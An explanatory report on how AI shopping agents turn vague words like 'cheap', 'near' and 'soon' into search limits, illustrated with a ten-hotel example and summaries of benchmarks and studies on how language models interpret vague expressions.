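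### The ten hotels at three distances

The table shows what the request selects if the agent measures from the central point and counts a hotel exactly at the limit as near.

| Limit for near | Hotels selected | Cheapest | Median price (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | F, G, H, I, J | F, 110 euros | 160 |
| 2 km | D, F, G, H, I, J | D, 85 euros | 145 |
| 3 km | C, D, E, F, G, H, I, J | C, 75 euros | 120 |

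Raising the limit from 1 to 2 km adds only hotel D, but it lowers the cheapest price by 25 euros. Raising it to 3 km adds C and E and lowers the cheapest price by another 10 euros. Walking 1, 2 or 3 km takes 12, 24 or 36 minutes each way. A buyer who plans to walk back for lunch every day will probably care more about the extra time than one who returns only at night.

An agent that sets the distance limit first also partly decides which prices count as cheap, because the limit determines which hotels it compares. Hotel G, at 130 euros, is below the median price with a limit of 1 or 2 km but above it with a limit of 3 km.

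A hard filter with a 1 km limit would remove F if the map placed it ten meters farther out, and a 3 km limit would remove C in the same way. Chen and colleagues instead score each hotel as one minus the ratio of its distance to the radius, so the score falls gradually with distance. With a radius of 2 km, J scores 0.85, F 0.50 and D 0.10. D stays on the list, but the agent can tell from the score that it is barely near. The score reaches zero at the radius, so the agent treats a hotel just inside the limit almost the same as one just outside it.

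### Just, recently and a long time ago

A person can say "I just celebrated my birthday" a few days after the party, but not "I just brushed my teeth" days after brushing them. Kenneweg, Deigmöller and colleagues (2025) set out to measure this difference in *A Factorized Probabilistic Model of the Semantics of Vague Temporal Adverbials*. Following 1985 research by Van Jaarsveld and Schreuder, they expected the acceptable delay to depend on how long an event lasts and how often it happens.

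Their data come from an online survey they first published in 2024. It covered four expressions ("just", "recently", "some time ago" and "long time ago") and six events (brushing teeth, a birthday, a vacation, a sabbatical, a year abroad and a marriage). For each event, 100 native speakers of English read sentences such as "Tom's birthday was 1 day ago" and rated how well each expression fitted. The survey used seven delays per event and produced 16,800 ratings, which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

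The model has one part for the event and one for the expression. The event part converts the time t since the event into a number x:

x = ½ × (1 + erf(t / (√2 × σ)))

The error function, erf, is a standard curve that rises from 0 toward 1. So x is 0.5 at the moment of the event and approaches 1 as time passes. The researchers interpret x as the probability that the event can count as having happened before now. How fast x rises depends on σ, which differs for each event. The best-fitting values of σ were about 16 hours for brushing teeth, 219 days for a birthday and 4.4 years for a marriage.

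The expression part turns x into a predicted rating:

rating = exp(−½ × ((x − μ) / s)²)

Each expression has its own μ, the value of x it fits best, and its own s, which determines how quickly the rating drops on either side. For "recently", μ is 0.45 and s is 0.09 for every event.

For a birthday 30 days ago, x is 0.555. The model's rating is 0.51 for "recently", 0.50 for "some time ago", 0.18 for "just" and 0.15 for "long time ago", so the first two fit about equally well. The next table shows when the rating for an expression crosses 0.5, the middle of the scale, calculated from the fitted values.

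| Event | "Just" falls to 0.5 after | "Recently" falls to 0.5 after | "Long time ago" rises to 0.5 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brushing teeth | 1.1 hours | 2.2 hours | 9.5 hours |
| Birthday | 15 days | 31 days | 4.4 months |
| Vacation | 19 days | 39 days | 5.5 months |
| Sabbatical | 38 days | 78 days | 11 months |
| Year abroad | 59 days | 121 days | 17 months |
| Marriage | 110 days | 228 days | 2.7 years |

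The same word covers about two hours for brushing teeth and seven and a half months for a marriage. The model assumes that the delays in each row keep the same proportions, so "recently" means a delay about twice as long as "just" for every event. It therefore needs only 14 numbers to describe all 24 combinations, one for each event and two for each expression.

Kenneweg and colleagues compared their model with a baseline that fits a separate curve to every combination and needs 48 numbers. Both had an average error of 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers prefer their model because it is simpler and needs only one more curve for each new event, although someone would still have to survey people about that event.

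An error of 0.20 is hard to interpret because the researchers compared the predictions with every individual rating. Part of the error is therefore disagreement between people, which no model of this kind could remove. The error was largest for "some time ago", at 0.28, compared with 0.16 for "just". The researchers also fitted and tested both models on the same ratings, so the result does not show how well either would predict ratings for a seventh event.

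### Language models and vague times

The same group tested language models on these expressions with *TRAVELER* (Kenneweg, Deigmöller and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 3,300 questions about invented household events, such as Tom eating risotto in the kitchen. Each question comes with a list of 5 to 100 dated events. Some questions name a date, some use expressions like "yesterday" or "last month", and some use one of the four vague expressions. A vague question might be "Did Tom eat risotto in the kitchen a long time ago?"

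To score the vague questions, the researchers ran seven surveys with 50 native speakers each and took the median rating as the probability that an expression fits. In one example, Tom ate risotto two hours ago and a week ago. "Long time ago" has a probability of 0 for the meal two hours ago and 0.75 for the meal a week ago. For the meal a week ago, a model that answers "yes" receives 0.75 points, and one that answers "no" receives 0.25.

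| Model | Explicit dates | Relative dates ("yesterday") | Vague expressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 84% | 34% | 26% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75% | 58% | 45% |
| Llama 3 70B | 92% | 74% | 41% |
| GPT-4 (0125) | 84% | 64% | 42% |
| Average | 84% | 58% | 39% |

The much lower scores for vague expressions are not on the same scale as those for explicit dates. In the risotto example, the best possible answer earns only 0.75, so even a respondent who matched the survey perfectly could not reach 100%. The models also scored 26 points lower on relative dates such as "yesterday", which are not vague, than on explicit dates. Much of their difficulty was with working out dates and searching the list. When the list grew from 5 to 100 events, scores on the vague questions fell by between 19 points for Llama 3 8B and 34 points for GPT-4.

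The prompt may also have lowered the models' scores on vague expressions. Kenneweg and colleagues tested candidate prompts only on explicit and relative dates. The one they chose had the models go through the events one by one and keep those that matched the question, which is easier to do with a date than with "recently". All four models date from early 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to what agents can do in 2026.

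### Soon for a birthday present and for a sofa

The survey and the benchmark both concern the past, so neither measured how long people will wait for something that is supposed to come soon. One could reverse the model's time axis and assume that the length of time "soon" covers varies with the event, as it does for "recently", but the researchers did not test this.

On the fitted curve, "recently" has a rating of 0.5 for a birthday 31 days ago. Reversing this curve to interpret "soon" would be risky, because an agent would then consider a present that arrives in 31 days a borderline case, even if the birthday is next week.

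Suppose a user asks an agent to order a birthday present that will arrive soon, and the birthday is in six days. A shop offers delivery in two days for 12 euros, in five days for 4 euros, or in nine days for free. The first two would arrive in time, so the agent has to decide whether an extra three days' allowance for delays is worth 8 euros. If the birthday is in four days, only the two-day delivery works. The word "soon" adds little once the agent knows the date, so an agent that doesn't know the date has to find it out before choosing.

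A sofa, unlike the present, may have no date by which it must arrive. Suppose one model is in stock and arrives in nine days, another takes four weeks, and a third, made to order, takes ten weeks. Nine days was too late for the present, but it is the fastest delivery for the sofa. A buyer who expected to wait ten weeks may call four weeks soon, but one who has already thrown out the old sofa may not. The comparison class here is the delivery times the buyer considers normal for furniture. The legal standard of delivery within a "reasonable time" also does not specify a number of days.

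A sofa can also arrive too early. If the buyer moves into a new apartment in two weeks, the sofa that comes in nine days arrives five days too early, while the four-week sofa would leave the buyer without one for two weeks. An agent that takes "soon" to mean "as early as possible" would pick the nine-day delivery. If the agent tells the buyer the delivery date before paying, the buyer can point out that the apartment will not be ready.

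## Turning cheap into a hotel search

After an agent decides what "near" means, it must turn "cheap" into something a hotel search can process. It can look for a label stored with each hotel, set a price limit, compare each price with those of the other hotels, score every hotel between 0 and 1, or rank the hotels by a mix of price and distance. For the same request, these methods can select C, D, F or none of the ten hotels.

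### Limit, direction and superlative

The search is difficult partly because buyers use "cheap" in more than one way. Suppose an employer refunds hotel bills up to 120 euros a night. Any room within that limit is cheap enough for this buyer and a lower price brings no benefit, so F is better than D because it is 800 meters closer. A student paying from savings may instead mean that every euro less is an improvement, to be weighed against a longer walk. The student may well prefer D, which costs 25 euros less than F.

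If either buyer had asked for "the cheapest hotel", the agent would have had no room to trade price against distance. It would only have had to choose the comparison class, since A is the cheapest hotel in the city and D is the cheapest within 2 km.

Labels and hard filters suit a buyer who uses "cheap" to mean below a limit, and rankings suit one who means the cheaper the better. A 120-euro filter treats D and F as equally acceptable, so it ignores the 25 euros that matter to the student. A ranking by price and distance has the opposite problem for the business traveler, because it rewards a saving that only the employer would notice.

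### Stored labels

Some booking systems store the word "cheap" itself instead of converting it to a number. Budzianowski and colleagues did this in *MultiWOZ* (2018), a collection of about 10,000 written conversations in which people book hotels, restaurants and trains. According to *MultiWOZ-DF* (2022), one person in each conversation played the user and received a list of goals, such as a hotel in a certain area and price category. Another played the agent, turned the requests into database queries and reported the results. *ConvLab-3* (2022), a toolkit for building dialogue systems, reproduces one of these goals, a hotel for six people in the "cheap price range" with parking and internet. The computer stores the price as "price range: cheap".

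The designers fixed the possible values in advance. A hotel is cheap, moderate or expensive, and it is in the center, north, south, east or west of the city. Each hotel's label comes with the database, so neither the user nor the agent decides which hotels count as cheap. The designers also generated the users' goals by random sampling, so the users did not choose whether to look for a cheap hotel.

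This makes the agent's work easy. In a copy of the conversations on Hugging Face, a website for sharing data and models, one user asks for "a cheap place to stay in the centre" and the agent replies that two guesthouses fit. In another conversation, the agent has found three cheap and two moderate guesthouses with free parking and asks which price range the user prefers. The user picks cheap, and the agent suggests one.

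But users can only ask for what the database has a field for. *Multi-domain Dialogue State Tracking as Dynamic Knowledge Graph Enhanced Question Answering* (2019) lists ten fields for hotels: name, area, price range, type, parking, stars, internet, and the day, length and number of people for the booking. None of them holds an amount of money or a distance, so a user can't ask for a room under 90 euros, a hotel within a 15-minute walk of the center, or one that is cheap for the center.

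Suppose someone labels the ten hotels cheap up to 100 euros, moderate up to 150 and expensive above that, and counts everything within 1 km as the center. Hotels A to E are then cheap and F to J are central, so no hotel is both. D, at 1.8 km, fails the distance condition just as A does at 6 km. F and G are both moderate, although F is 20 euros cheaper.

MultiWOZ gave some users conditions that no hotel met. When the agent reported that there was no match, these users switched to alternative values from their instructions. A real buyer has no such instructions and must decide whether to pay more or stay farther out.

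Researchers still use the database to test language models, though not on vague words. In *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue*, Kartáč, Lango and Dušek (2026) adapted it slightly and asked eight models questions with exact answers, such as the total price for five guests or the distance from a hotel to a restaurant.

### Hard filters and an instruction against them

With a hard filter, the agent sets the limits itself. Limits of 120 euros and 2 km leave both D and F, so it needs another rule to choose between them. Limits of 80 euros and 2 km leave nothing, so it has to relax one of them. Raising the price limit by 5 euros gives D, while extending the distance limit to 3 km gives C, which costs 10 euros less than D but is 1.2 km farther away.

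Some designers tell their software not to turn vague words into filters. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, do this in CoShop, a benchmark that tests how well AI agents find out what simulated shoppers want. The agents recommend clothes, films and books from a catalog. Before each search, a language model turns the agent's query into simple filters, for example that a film's genre must include comedy.

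This model is instructed to filter only on obvious intent. A query for a "popular" book does not justify a minimum rating or number of ratings, because "that is reading too much into the string", and "recent" does not justify a filter on the year. The instruction does not mention "cheap", but it rules out any filter the query does not clearly imply, so a model that follows it would probably not set a price limit for "cheap" either.

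The main argument for the instruction is that a wrong filter is hard to notice. Suppose the model takes "recent" to mean published since 2020, and the shopper would have loved a novel from 2018. The filter removes the novel, and if enough other books remain, the search never shows it. Without the filter, the search can still rank the novel by how closely its description matches the query. "Cheap" at least clearly refers to price, while "popular" could refer to either the average rating or the number of ratings.

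The argument against this is that the vague word then affects the results only through text similarity. CoShop's search engine ranks items by how similar their descriptions are to the query. In a hotel search that works this way, a hotel described as cheap could rank above a less expensive one described as charming. The search could also return hotel J, which is clearly not cheap at 320 euros. One solution is to set a generous price limit and rank the remaining hotels. A limit of 200 euros removes only I and J and keeps every hotel that a buyer might plausibly call cheap.

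CoShop's search tool also ignores any condition that would leave no items, so the order of the conditions can matter. If a tool applies an 80-euro limit first, it keeps A, B and C and must then ignore a 2 km limit. If it applies the distance limit first, it keeps the six hotels within 2 km and ignores the price limit. Saracay and colleagues have their tool try several orders.

The shoppers in CoShop don't use vague words for price. CoShop sets each shopper's price limit by rounding the price of the item they have in mind up to the next $10. A shopper whose ideal shirt costs $15.93 wants to pay at most $20. Price matters only as a limit, so a $19 shirt suits this shopper as well as a $12 one.

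### Rules relative to the other hotels

An agent can derive the limit from the prices of the hotels it compares instead of choosing a number of euros. The table applies three rules for doing this, first to all ten hotels and then only to the six within 2 km.

| Cheap means | All ten hotels | Hotels within 2 km |
|---|---|---|
| in the cheapest third | A, B, C | D, F |
| in the lowest 29% of the price range | A to G (up to 131.85 euros) | D, F, G (up to 153.15 euros) |
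| at most the median minus the median absolute deviation | A, B (up to 70 euros) | D (up to 97.50 euros) |

In the first column, the number of cheap hotels ranges from two to seven depending only on the rule. The comparison class also matters. If an agent takes the cheapest third of the whole city and then looks for hotels within 2 km, it finds none. If it first selects the hotels within 2 km and then takes their cheapest third, it finds D and F. The second procedure fits a buyer who has already decided to stay near the center and wants to spend little there.

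The 29% rule comes from the experiments on tall objects, which did not test prices. The lowest price is 55 euros and the range is 320 − 55 = 265 euros, so the limit is 55 + 0.29 × 265 = 131.85 euros. Hotel G, at 130 euros, counts as cheap although it costs more than six of the other nine hotels. Without hotel J, the most expensive, the limit would fall to 99.95 euros, and F and G would no longer qualify. At 16% and 42%, roughly the ends of the spread that Pezzelle and Fernández used, the limits are about 97 and 166 euros, so five and eight hotels count as cheap, respectively.

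The median absolute deviation measures how far prices typically are from the median. The median here is 102.50 euros, and half of the ten prices lie within 32.50 euros of it, so the limit is 70 euros. If J raised its price to 1,000 euros, this limit would stay the same, but the 29% rule would give a limit of 329 euros.

*Sentifiers* (Setlur and Kumar, 2020) describes a program that answers questions about data with charts and uses the median rule when nothing better is available. It handles words such as "struggling" or "safe", which, unlike "cheap", do not refer to one obvious quantity. If someone asks which countries are struggling, the program selects related columns, such as income and life expectancy, and shows the countries at the low end. Setlur and Kumar note that another system, Ask Data, already derives a range for "cheap" from the data's statistics.

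The program does the opposite of the CoShop instruction and turns vague words into numbers, but it also displays the range above the chart, with sliders to change it. All ten volunteers in a test used these controls, and 69% of their changes were to the ranges. One said the range had seemed too high. Another, who had asked for affordable countries and got a range of incomes, had expected the program to consider inflation too. The test was small and did not involve buying anything, but a wrong first guess did little harm because the volunteers could see and correct it. If a purchasing agent books a room without showing its limit, the buyer can't correct that limit before the booking.

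A relative rule also labels some hotels cheap however high prices are. If every hotel on the list tripled its price during a trade fair, the cheapest third would still be A, B and C, now at 165, 195 and 225 euros, while a fixed 100-euro limit would return nothing. A buyer who could travel a week later may prefer the empty result, but one who has to attend the fair needs a room anyway.

### Fuzzy scores

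All the rules so far divide hotels into cheap and not cheap. In fuzzy logic, a hotel can instead be cheap to a degree between 0 and 1. *A fuzzy logic based method for efficient retrieval of vague and uncertain spatial expressions* (Kanagavalli and Raja, 2013) proposes using such degrees to find texts about places. In its example, a document can be highly relevant to degree 0.7, moderately relevant to degree 0.5 and not relevant to degree 0.1. These numbers measure how well each description fits. They aren't probabilities, since they add up to 1.3.

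The paper also mentions a way to find such degrees for distance. Hotel websites often say that a hotel is "within walking distance" of a landmark, so researchers can collect these claims and compare them with the actual distances. A distance at which many hotels use the phrase gets a high score. However, hotels may use the phrase more generously than guests would, because they want to attract customers. The paper is a proposal and reports no tests.

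For the ten hotels, suppose that a price of 60 euros or less is fully cheap, one of 160 euros or more is not cheap at all, and the score falls evenly in between. Similarly, a hotel within 1 km is fully near and one 3 km or more away is not near at all. A hotel has to be both cheap and near, so the agent must combine the two scores. It can take the lower one or multiply them.

| Hotel | Cheap | Near | Lower score | Product |
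|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.85 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| E | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| F | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| G | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| H, I, J | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

Hotel D ranks first if the agent uses each hotel's lower score, and F ranks first if it multiplies the scores. Nothing in the buyer's request favors one calculation over the other. Averaging would be a poor choice because J, at 320 euros, would still get 0.50 for its location alone.

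Fuzzy scores avoid the abrupt jump of a hard filter, but someone still has to decide where they start and end. If the cheapness score reached zero at 130 euros instead of 160, D would beat F with either method.

### Ranking by price and distance

A ranking can skip the question of what is cheap or near and ask how much a shorter distance is worth. The agent adds a fixed amount per kilometer to each price and picks the hotel with the lowest total:

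total = price + rate × distance

At 15 euros per km, D has the lowest total, 85 + 15 × 1.8 = 112 euros, followed by C with 120 and F with 125. At 40 euros per km, F has the lowest total, 110 + 40 × 1.0 = 150 euros, followed by D with 157. The next table shows which hotel comes first at each rate.

| Rate (euros per km) | Hotel with the lowest total |
|---|---|
| below 6.67 | A |
| 6.67 to 8.33 | C |
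| 8.33 to 31.25 | D |
| 31.25 to 100 | F |
| 100 to 500 | H |
| 500 to 1,100 | I |
| above 1,100 | J |

D stays first over a fairly wide range of rates, so the agent can get the rate quite wrong without changing the booking. The buyer does not need to know the rate either. A buyer who prefers F to D is willing to pay 25 euros to be 0.8 km closer, so their rate is at least 31.25 euros per km.

The rate also depends on the trip. At 5 km an hour, each extra kilometer adds 24 minutes to a walk to the center and back. A buyer who values an hour at 50 euros and makes this trip once a day has a rate of 20 euros per km, which puts D first. If they also return to the hotel at lunchtime, the rate doubles to 40 euros per km and F comes first.

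This method doesn't cap price or distance, so at 5 euros per km it picks A, even though A is 6 km from the center. It also can't represent some simple preferences, such as a buyer's wish for the lowest price within a ten-minute walk, or about 830 meters. The right hotel for that buyer is G, at 130 euros, but G never has the lowest total by itself. It ties with F and H at 100 euros per km, and one of those two beats it at every other rate. An agent can handle this buyer by filtering out hotels beyond 830 meters and then sorting the rest by price.

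### Finding the cheapest product

A buyer who asks for the cheapest product gives the agent a precise goal, but the agent still has to find every relevant offer. *WebMall* (Peeters, Steiner and colleagues, 2025) tests this in four simulated online shops with 4,421 offers for electronics. Its 91 tasks include finding the cheapest offer for a particular phone and finding compact keyboards for working remotely on a laptop. Experts wrote the tasks and decided which offers were correct.

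The April 2026 version compares OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with Qwen 3.6 Plus. The table covers agents that read the structure of each web page as text. Some could also keep notes as they went from shop to shop. Each cell shows the share of tasks in which the agent returned exactly the right offers, followed by the F1 score, which gives partial credit and falls when an agent misses correct offers or adds wrong ones.

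| Task group | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 with notes | Qwen 3.6 Plus | Qwen 3.6 Plus with notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific products | 69% / 85% | 65% / 77% | 52% / 74% | 69% / 78% |
| Cheapest product | 54% / 65% | 63% / 68% | 54% / 62% | 54% / 62% |
| Vague requests | 64% / 85% | 55% / 77% | 38% / 56% | 44% / 59% |

Without notes, GPT-5.4 did better on vague requests than on finding the cheapest product. One reason may be that missing an offer matters less when the request is vague. An agent looking for a phone under 500 euros can miss several offers and still return a good one, but an agent looking for the cheapest phone will be wrong if it misses the lowest offer. Notes raised GPT-5.4's result for the cheapest product from 54% to 63%, which fits this explanation, but they did not raise Qwen's.

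The groups do not separate vague from precise requests cleanly. The cheapest-product group includes a search for "mid-tier" graphics cards, and the vague group includes finding processors that fit a given motherboard, which is not a vague request. For the vague requests, only the experts' list counts as correct, so an agent that interprets "compact" slightly differently loses points. None of the example tasks asks for a "cheap" product rather than "the cheapest", so the results don't measure how well an agent would choose a price limit.

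The same agents were much better at buying. When Peeters and colleagues told them which products to put in the cart or pay for, GPT-5.4 completed every task, with or without notes. So if such an agent overlooks the cheapest offer, it will probably buy a more expensive one without trouble.

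## How language models put numbers on vague words

When an agent searches for a cheap hotel, its language model often sets the price limit by reading the request and writing a number into a search form. Unless a designer has fixed the limit in advance, the number depends on the model's training and the rest of the prompt. Researchers have asked models what vague words mean and compared the answers with people's. More recently, they have let models act on such words and recorded the values they set. Both kinds of test matter because a model that explains a word sensibly may still not apply that meaning when it picks a value.

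### "Strong" in a tug-of-war game

In *Evaluating statistical language models as pragmatic reasoners*, an early test now mainly of historical interest, Lipkin, Wong and colleagues (2023) asked whether a language model could estimate the threshold for "strong" directly, without the Bayesian model's step-by-step calculation. They used code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model for writing programs, and an imaginary game of tug-of-war.

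The model first read a short program that described the game. Each player had a strength, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20. The model then read a sentence such as "Jack is strong", which it had to translate into a line of the program stating that Jack's strength is greater than a threshold θ. The researchers prepared eleven versions of this line, with θ at 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100, and recorded the probability the model assigned to each one. This gave a distribution over thresholds instead of a single number.

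They then adjusted the width of the distribution:

P(θ) = p(θ)^α / (sum of p^α over all eleven thresholds)

Here p(θ) is the model's probability for the line with threshold θ. An exponent α below 1 makes the probabilities more even. With α = 0.5, for example, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. The researchers chose α for each sentence by fitting the model to people's answers to the other sentences, so the width of the model's distribution depended partly on those answers.

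Sixty people, 30 in each of two experiments, read the same sentences and marked the threshold with a slider. Lipkin and colleagues counted the model as matching people if its distribution was significantly closer to theirs than randomly shuffled versions were. This is a modest standard, because a distribution with the wrong shape can meet it if its peak is in roughly the right place.

In the first experiment, the model matched people on every description of Jack's strength that contained no negation, including "very strong". In the second, the program described three leagues, with average strengths of 30 for beginners, 50 for intermediate players and 70 for professionals. The sentences described Jack as, for instance, very strong for a beginner, for a "novice" or for "someone new to the game". The model matched people on 17 of 18 sentences, and the exception was one of the indirect descriptions.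 It could therefore work out the comparison class from a hint, as a hotel agent must when a buyer asks for something "cheap for a place by the cathedral".

The model did much worse on "not strong" and "weak", matching people only on a control sentence that stated an exact threshold, "at most average strength". For "not weak", it matched people on half of the sentences.

The thresholds that code-davinci-002 set for "weak" were too high. A player counts as weak if their strength is below the threshold, so the model would call too many players weak. For example, if people put the threshold at 35 and the model put it at 45, people would call 23% of players weak and the model would call 40% weak. "Cheap" also sets a maximum, so a model that made the same mistake there would accept prices that the buyer finds too high. However, the experiment did not include prices, and code-davinci-002 is several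 generations old, so this error may not affect current agents.

### Prices and the word "expensive"

In *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models*, Tsvilodub, Fränken and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro about the prices of an electric kettle, a watch and a laptop. Kao and colleagues had asked people the same questions in 2014. For some questions, the models estimated how likely someone is to pay a given price, or how likely the buyer is to find that price expensive. Other questions required more interpretation. A friend asks the buyer whether the item was expensive, the buyer replies with an amount, and the model estimates what the item really cost.

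The table shows how closely the models' answers correlate with people's, where 1 is a perfect correlation. In the last two rows, the prompt included a worked example about a toaster.

| Question | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is this price? | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Does the buyer find it expensive? | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| What did it really cost, given the reply? | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
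| The same, with an example that considers prices and the speaker's goals | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| The same, with an example that considers only normal prices | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.77 |

The models' estimates of normal prices, and of which prices people find expensive, were close to people's. But these two sets of questions used only prices of 50, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 dollars, and each of those plus one dollar. The high correlations show that the models can distinguish a normal price for a kettle from an absurd one. An agent also has to decide whether 95 or 110 euros is cheap for a hotel room, but the experiment did not test differences of that size.

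The third row of the table shows that the models took exaggerated prices literally more often than people did. When someone says a kettle cost $10,000, people conclude that the speaker is exaggerating and found it too expensive. Of the models, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet became steadily more likely to assume exaggeration as the stated price rose. Buyers also exaggerate in requests, such as "I'm not paying a thousand euros for a bed". An agent that took this as a limit of 1,000 euros would consider hotel J acceptable at 320 euros.

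People were slightly more inclined to take a price like $51 as exact than one like $50, but the models had a much stronger tendency to take the round price as exact. An agent that treated budgets the way the models treated prices would read "100 euros a night" as a strict limit.

To find the cause, the researchers put each model's own estimates of prices and of what counts as expensive into a Bayesian model of the conversation. The Bayesian model's predictions correlated above 0.9 with people's answers, although the researchers had fitted two of its settings to those answers. So the language models' estimates contained the necessary information, but when the models answered directly, they did not combine it as people do. The worked examples helped, and the one that considered only normal prices helped all three models most. A designer could instruct an agent to consider normal hotel prices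 before it interprets "cheap", though Tsvilodub and colleagues did not test purchase requests.

### A guessing game from cheap to expensive

*On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) describes a test on many more words, based on the party game Wavelength. One player knows a number between 0 and 100 on a scale between two opposites and gives a clue, and another player uses the clue to guess the number. On the scale from hot (0) to cold (100), for example, the clue for 70 was "early winter", and people's average guess was 76.3.

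The researchers chose 50 pairs of opposites and two target numbers for each pair, which made 100 problems. They recruited 708 people to write clues and guess numbers. For each problem, they collected five clues from participants, added one of their own and kept the one that led to the best guesses. They then compared 40 human guesses per problem with those of 13 language models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

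The larger models guessed about as well as people. With the human clues, people's average guess missed the target by 9.0 points, Qwen3 32B missed by 9.9 and Llama 3.3 70B by 8.5. Always guessing 50 would miss by about 25 points, since the targets were spread roughly evenly over the scale. The best model from each developer typically had a correlation above 0.9 with people's average guesses. Small models did much worse. Llama 3.2 3B missed by about 22 points, even with an added step of Bayesian reasoning.

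These scores cover all 50 scales together, so they do not show how well the models handled cheap and expensive. The researchers suggest that some people may place an iPhone closer to expensive than a Toyota, although the car costs far more, because they compare the iPhone with other phones and the Toyota with other cars. If a model uses a different comparison class from the buyer, it can badly misjudge what the buyer means by "cheap" even when it knows every price.

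Even the good models' guesses for a clue clustered around one or two values, while people's guesses were spread over a range. Asking the models to reason step by step generally brought their distributions closer to people's but did not remove the difference. People may also disagree more than these results suggest, because the researchers discarded clues from which people guessed badly.

An agent will be overconfident if its model's answers vary less than buyers' answers do. Suppose a third of buyers take cheap to mean at most 80 euros, a third at most 100 and a third at most 120. A model that always answers 100 gives the correct average, but an agent that relies on it will book hotel D at 85 euros as a clearly cheap room, and a third of buyers will disagree.

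The researchers also tested models as clue-givers. People's guesses missed by 15.5 points when Qwen3 32B wrote the clues without extra reasoning, compared with 9.0 when humans wrote them. Adding Bayesian reasoning to the model reduced the error to about 12 points. Agents also choose vague words, for example when they describe a hotel to the buyer as "reasonably central". Giving the distance, such as 1.8 km, leaves less room for misunderstanding.

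### Ten words for "more" in a tool call

In all these experiments, the models only gave opinions or guesses. Tabach (2026), in *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, tested what a model does when it has to act on a vague word. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, had to set how a company's architects divide their time among three tasks, with the shares adding up to 100%. The model could change the shares with a tool that accepts only numbers, and a program then calculated what the new division would be worth to the company.

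Tabach used ten words, in a presumed order from weak to strong: slightly, marginally, somewhat, mildly, moderately, considerably, substantially, significantly, drastically and dramatically. In the first condition, the instruction was "Architects should spend [word] more time on innovation", without the share of time they currently spent on it. In the second, Tabach gave the model the current share, for example 25%, and asked it to increase innovation slightly, somewhat and so on. Tabach tested ten starting shares between 0% and 89%.

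Each combination ran 30 times, which makes 300 runs without a starting share and 3,000 with one. Ten control runs gave the model an exact percentage, which it set correctly every time. Tabach did all of this at two settings of temperature, which controls how much chance enters a model's output, for a total of 6,620 runs. The next table shows results at temperature 0, where the output varies least.

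| Word | Median share without a starting value | Runs without a change at a starting share of 89% |
|---|---|---|
| slightly, marginally, somewhat, mildly | 50% each | 0 of 30 each |
| moderately | 45% | 0 of 30 |
| considerably, substantially, significantly | 60 to 70% | 30 of 30 each |
| dramatically | 70% | 29 of 30 |
| drastically | 70% | 2 of 30 |

Without a starting value, the ten words produced only five different medians. The four weakest words all led to 50% in every run. Words presumed to be stronger generally led the model to set a larger share, with a rank correlation of 0.845. One exception was "moderately", which gave a lower share than "slightly". Tabach suggests that the model may have taken it as a call for restraint, as in "keep it moderate".

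It isn't clear why the model chose 50% so often. Tabach suggests that 50% may be a common default in training data, or that training on human feedback may favor moderate answers. The experiment did not include an instruction without any of the ten words, such as "increase innovation", so the model may choose 50% for any request for an increase. The instruction also gave the model no starting value. Similarly, a buyer who asks for a "slightly cheaper" hotel without saying cheaper than which one gives the agent no price to compare against.

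The program's results for the ten words differed by up to about $250,000. Changing only the adverb can therefore alter the outcome considerably, though the dollar amount is meaningless outside this invented company.

### The starting value and the refusals

When the prompt contained the current share, that number affected the share the model set far more than the word did. Tabach ranked all the shares the model set and calculated how much of the variation in rank each factor accounted for on its own. The current share accounted for 0.782 of the variation and the word for 0.079. The two figures come from separate tests, so they can't be added together.

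Part of this difference comes from the design. The model had to increase a share that started anywhere between 0% and 89%, so a high start nearly always led to a high result. Even if someone consistently added 5 points for "slightly" and 15 for "drastically", the starting value would still explain most of the variation.

The results at individual starting values are better evidence that the model made little use of the words. From a start of 0% or 5%, the median share was about 40 points higher for strong words than for weak ones. The difference was 5 points from a start of 50% and zero from 75%, where "slightly" and "drastically" both led to a median of 80%, although the share could have risen to 100%. In 1959, the psychologist Norman Cliff argued from surveys that adverbs such as "slightly" and "extremely" strengthen or weaken an adjective by a stable factor, but in this experiment the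 effect of the words depended on the starting value.

For starting values up to 25%, the word accounted for 65.3% of the variation in rank and the starting value for 12.5%. For starting values from 32% to 75%, the word accounted for 6.5% and the starting value for 88.0%. Tabach chose the dividing line after seeing the results, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the general pattern.

When the starting share was 89%, the model left it unchanged in 121 of 300 runs. It replied in text instead of using the tool, usually because the shares had to add up to 100%. As the table shows, this happened with the strong words, but hardly ever with "drastically", which led to a median of 91.2%. Tabach suggests that the model took "drastically" to mean as much as possible, which it could still do, while "considerably" called for an increase too large to fit. Replacing "drastically" with "dramatically"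 would have resulted in no change instead of a small increase.

A hotel search can run into a similar limit. Suppose a buyer has a room at hotel B for 65 euros and asks for something considerably cheaper. The only cheaper room, at hotel A, costs 55 euros. An agent that booked it would fall short of the request, while one that did nothing might leave the buyer waiting for a new booking. The agent would solve the problem by telling the buyer that the 55-euro room is the only cheaper one. When the model made no change in the experiment, it explained why, so a person reading along would have noticed. In an automatic process that reads only the tool's output, the request would have had no effect.

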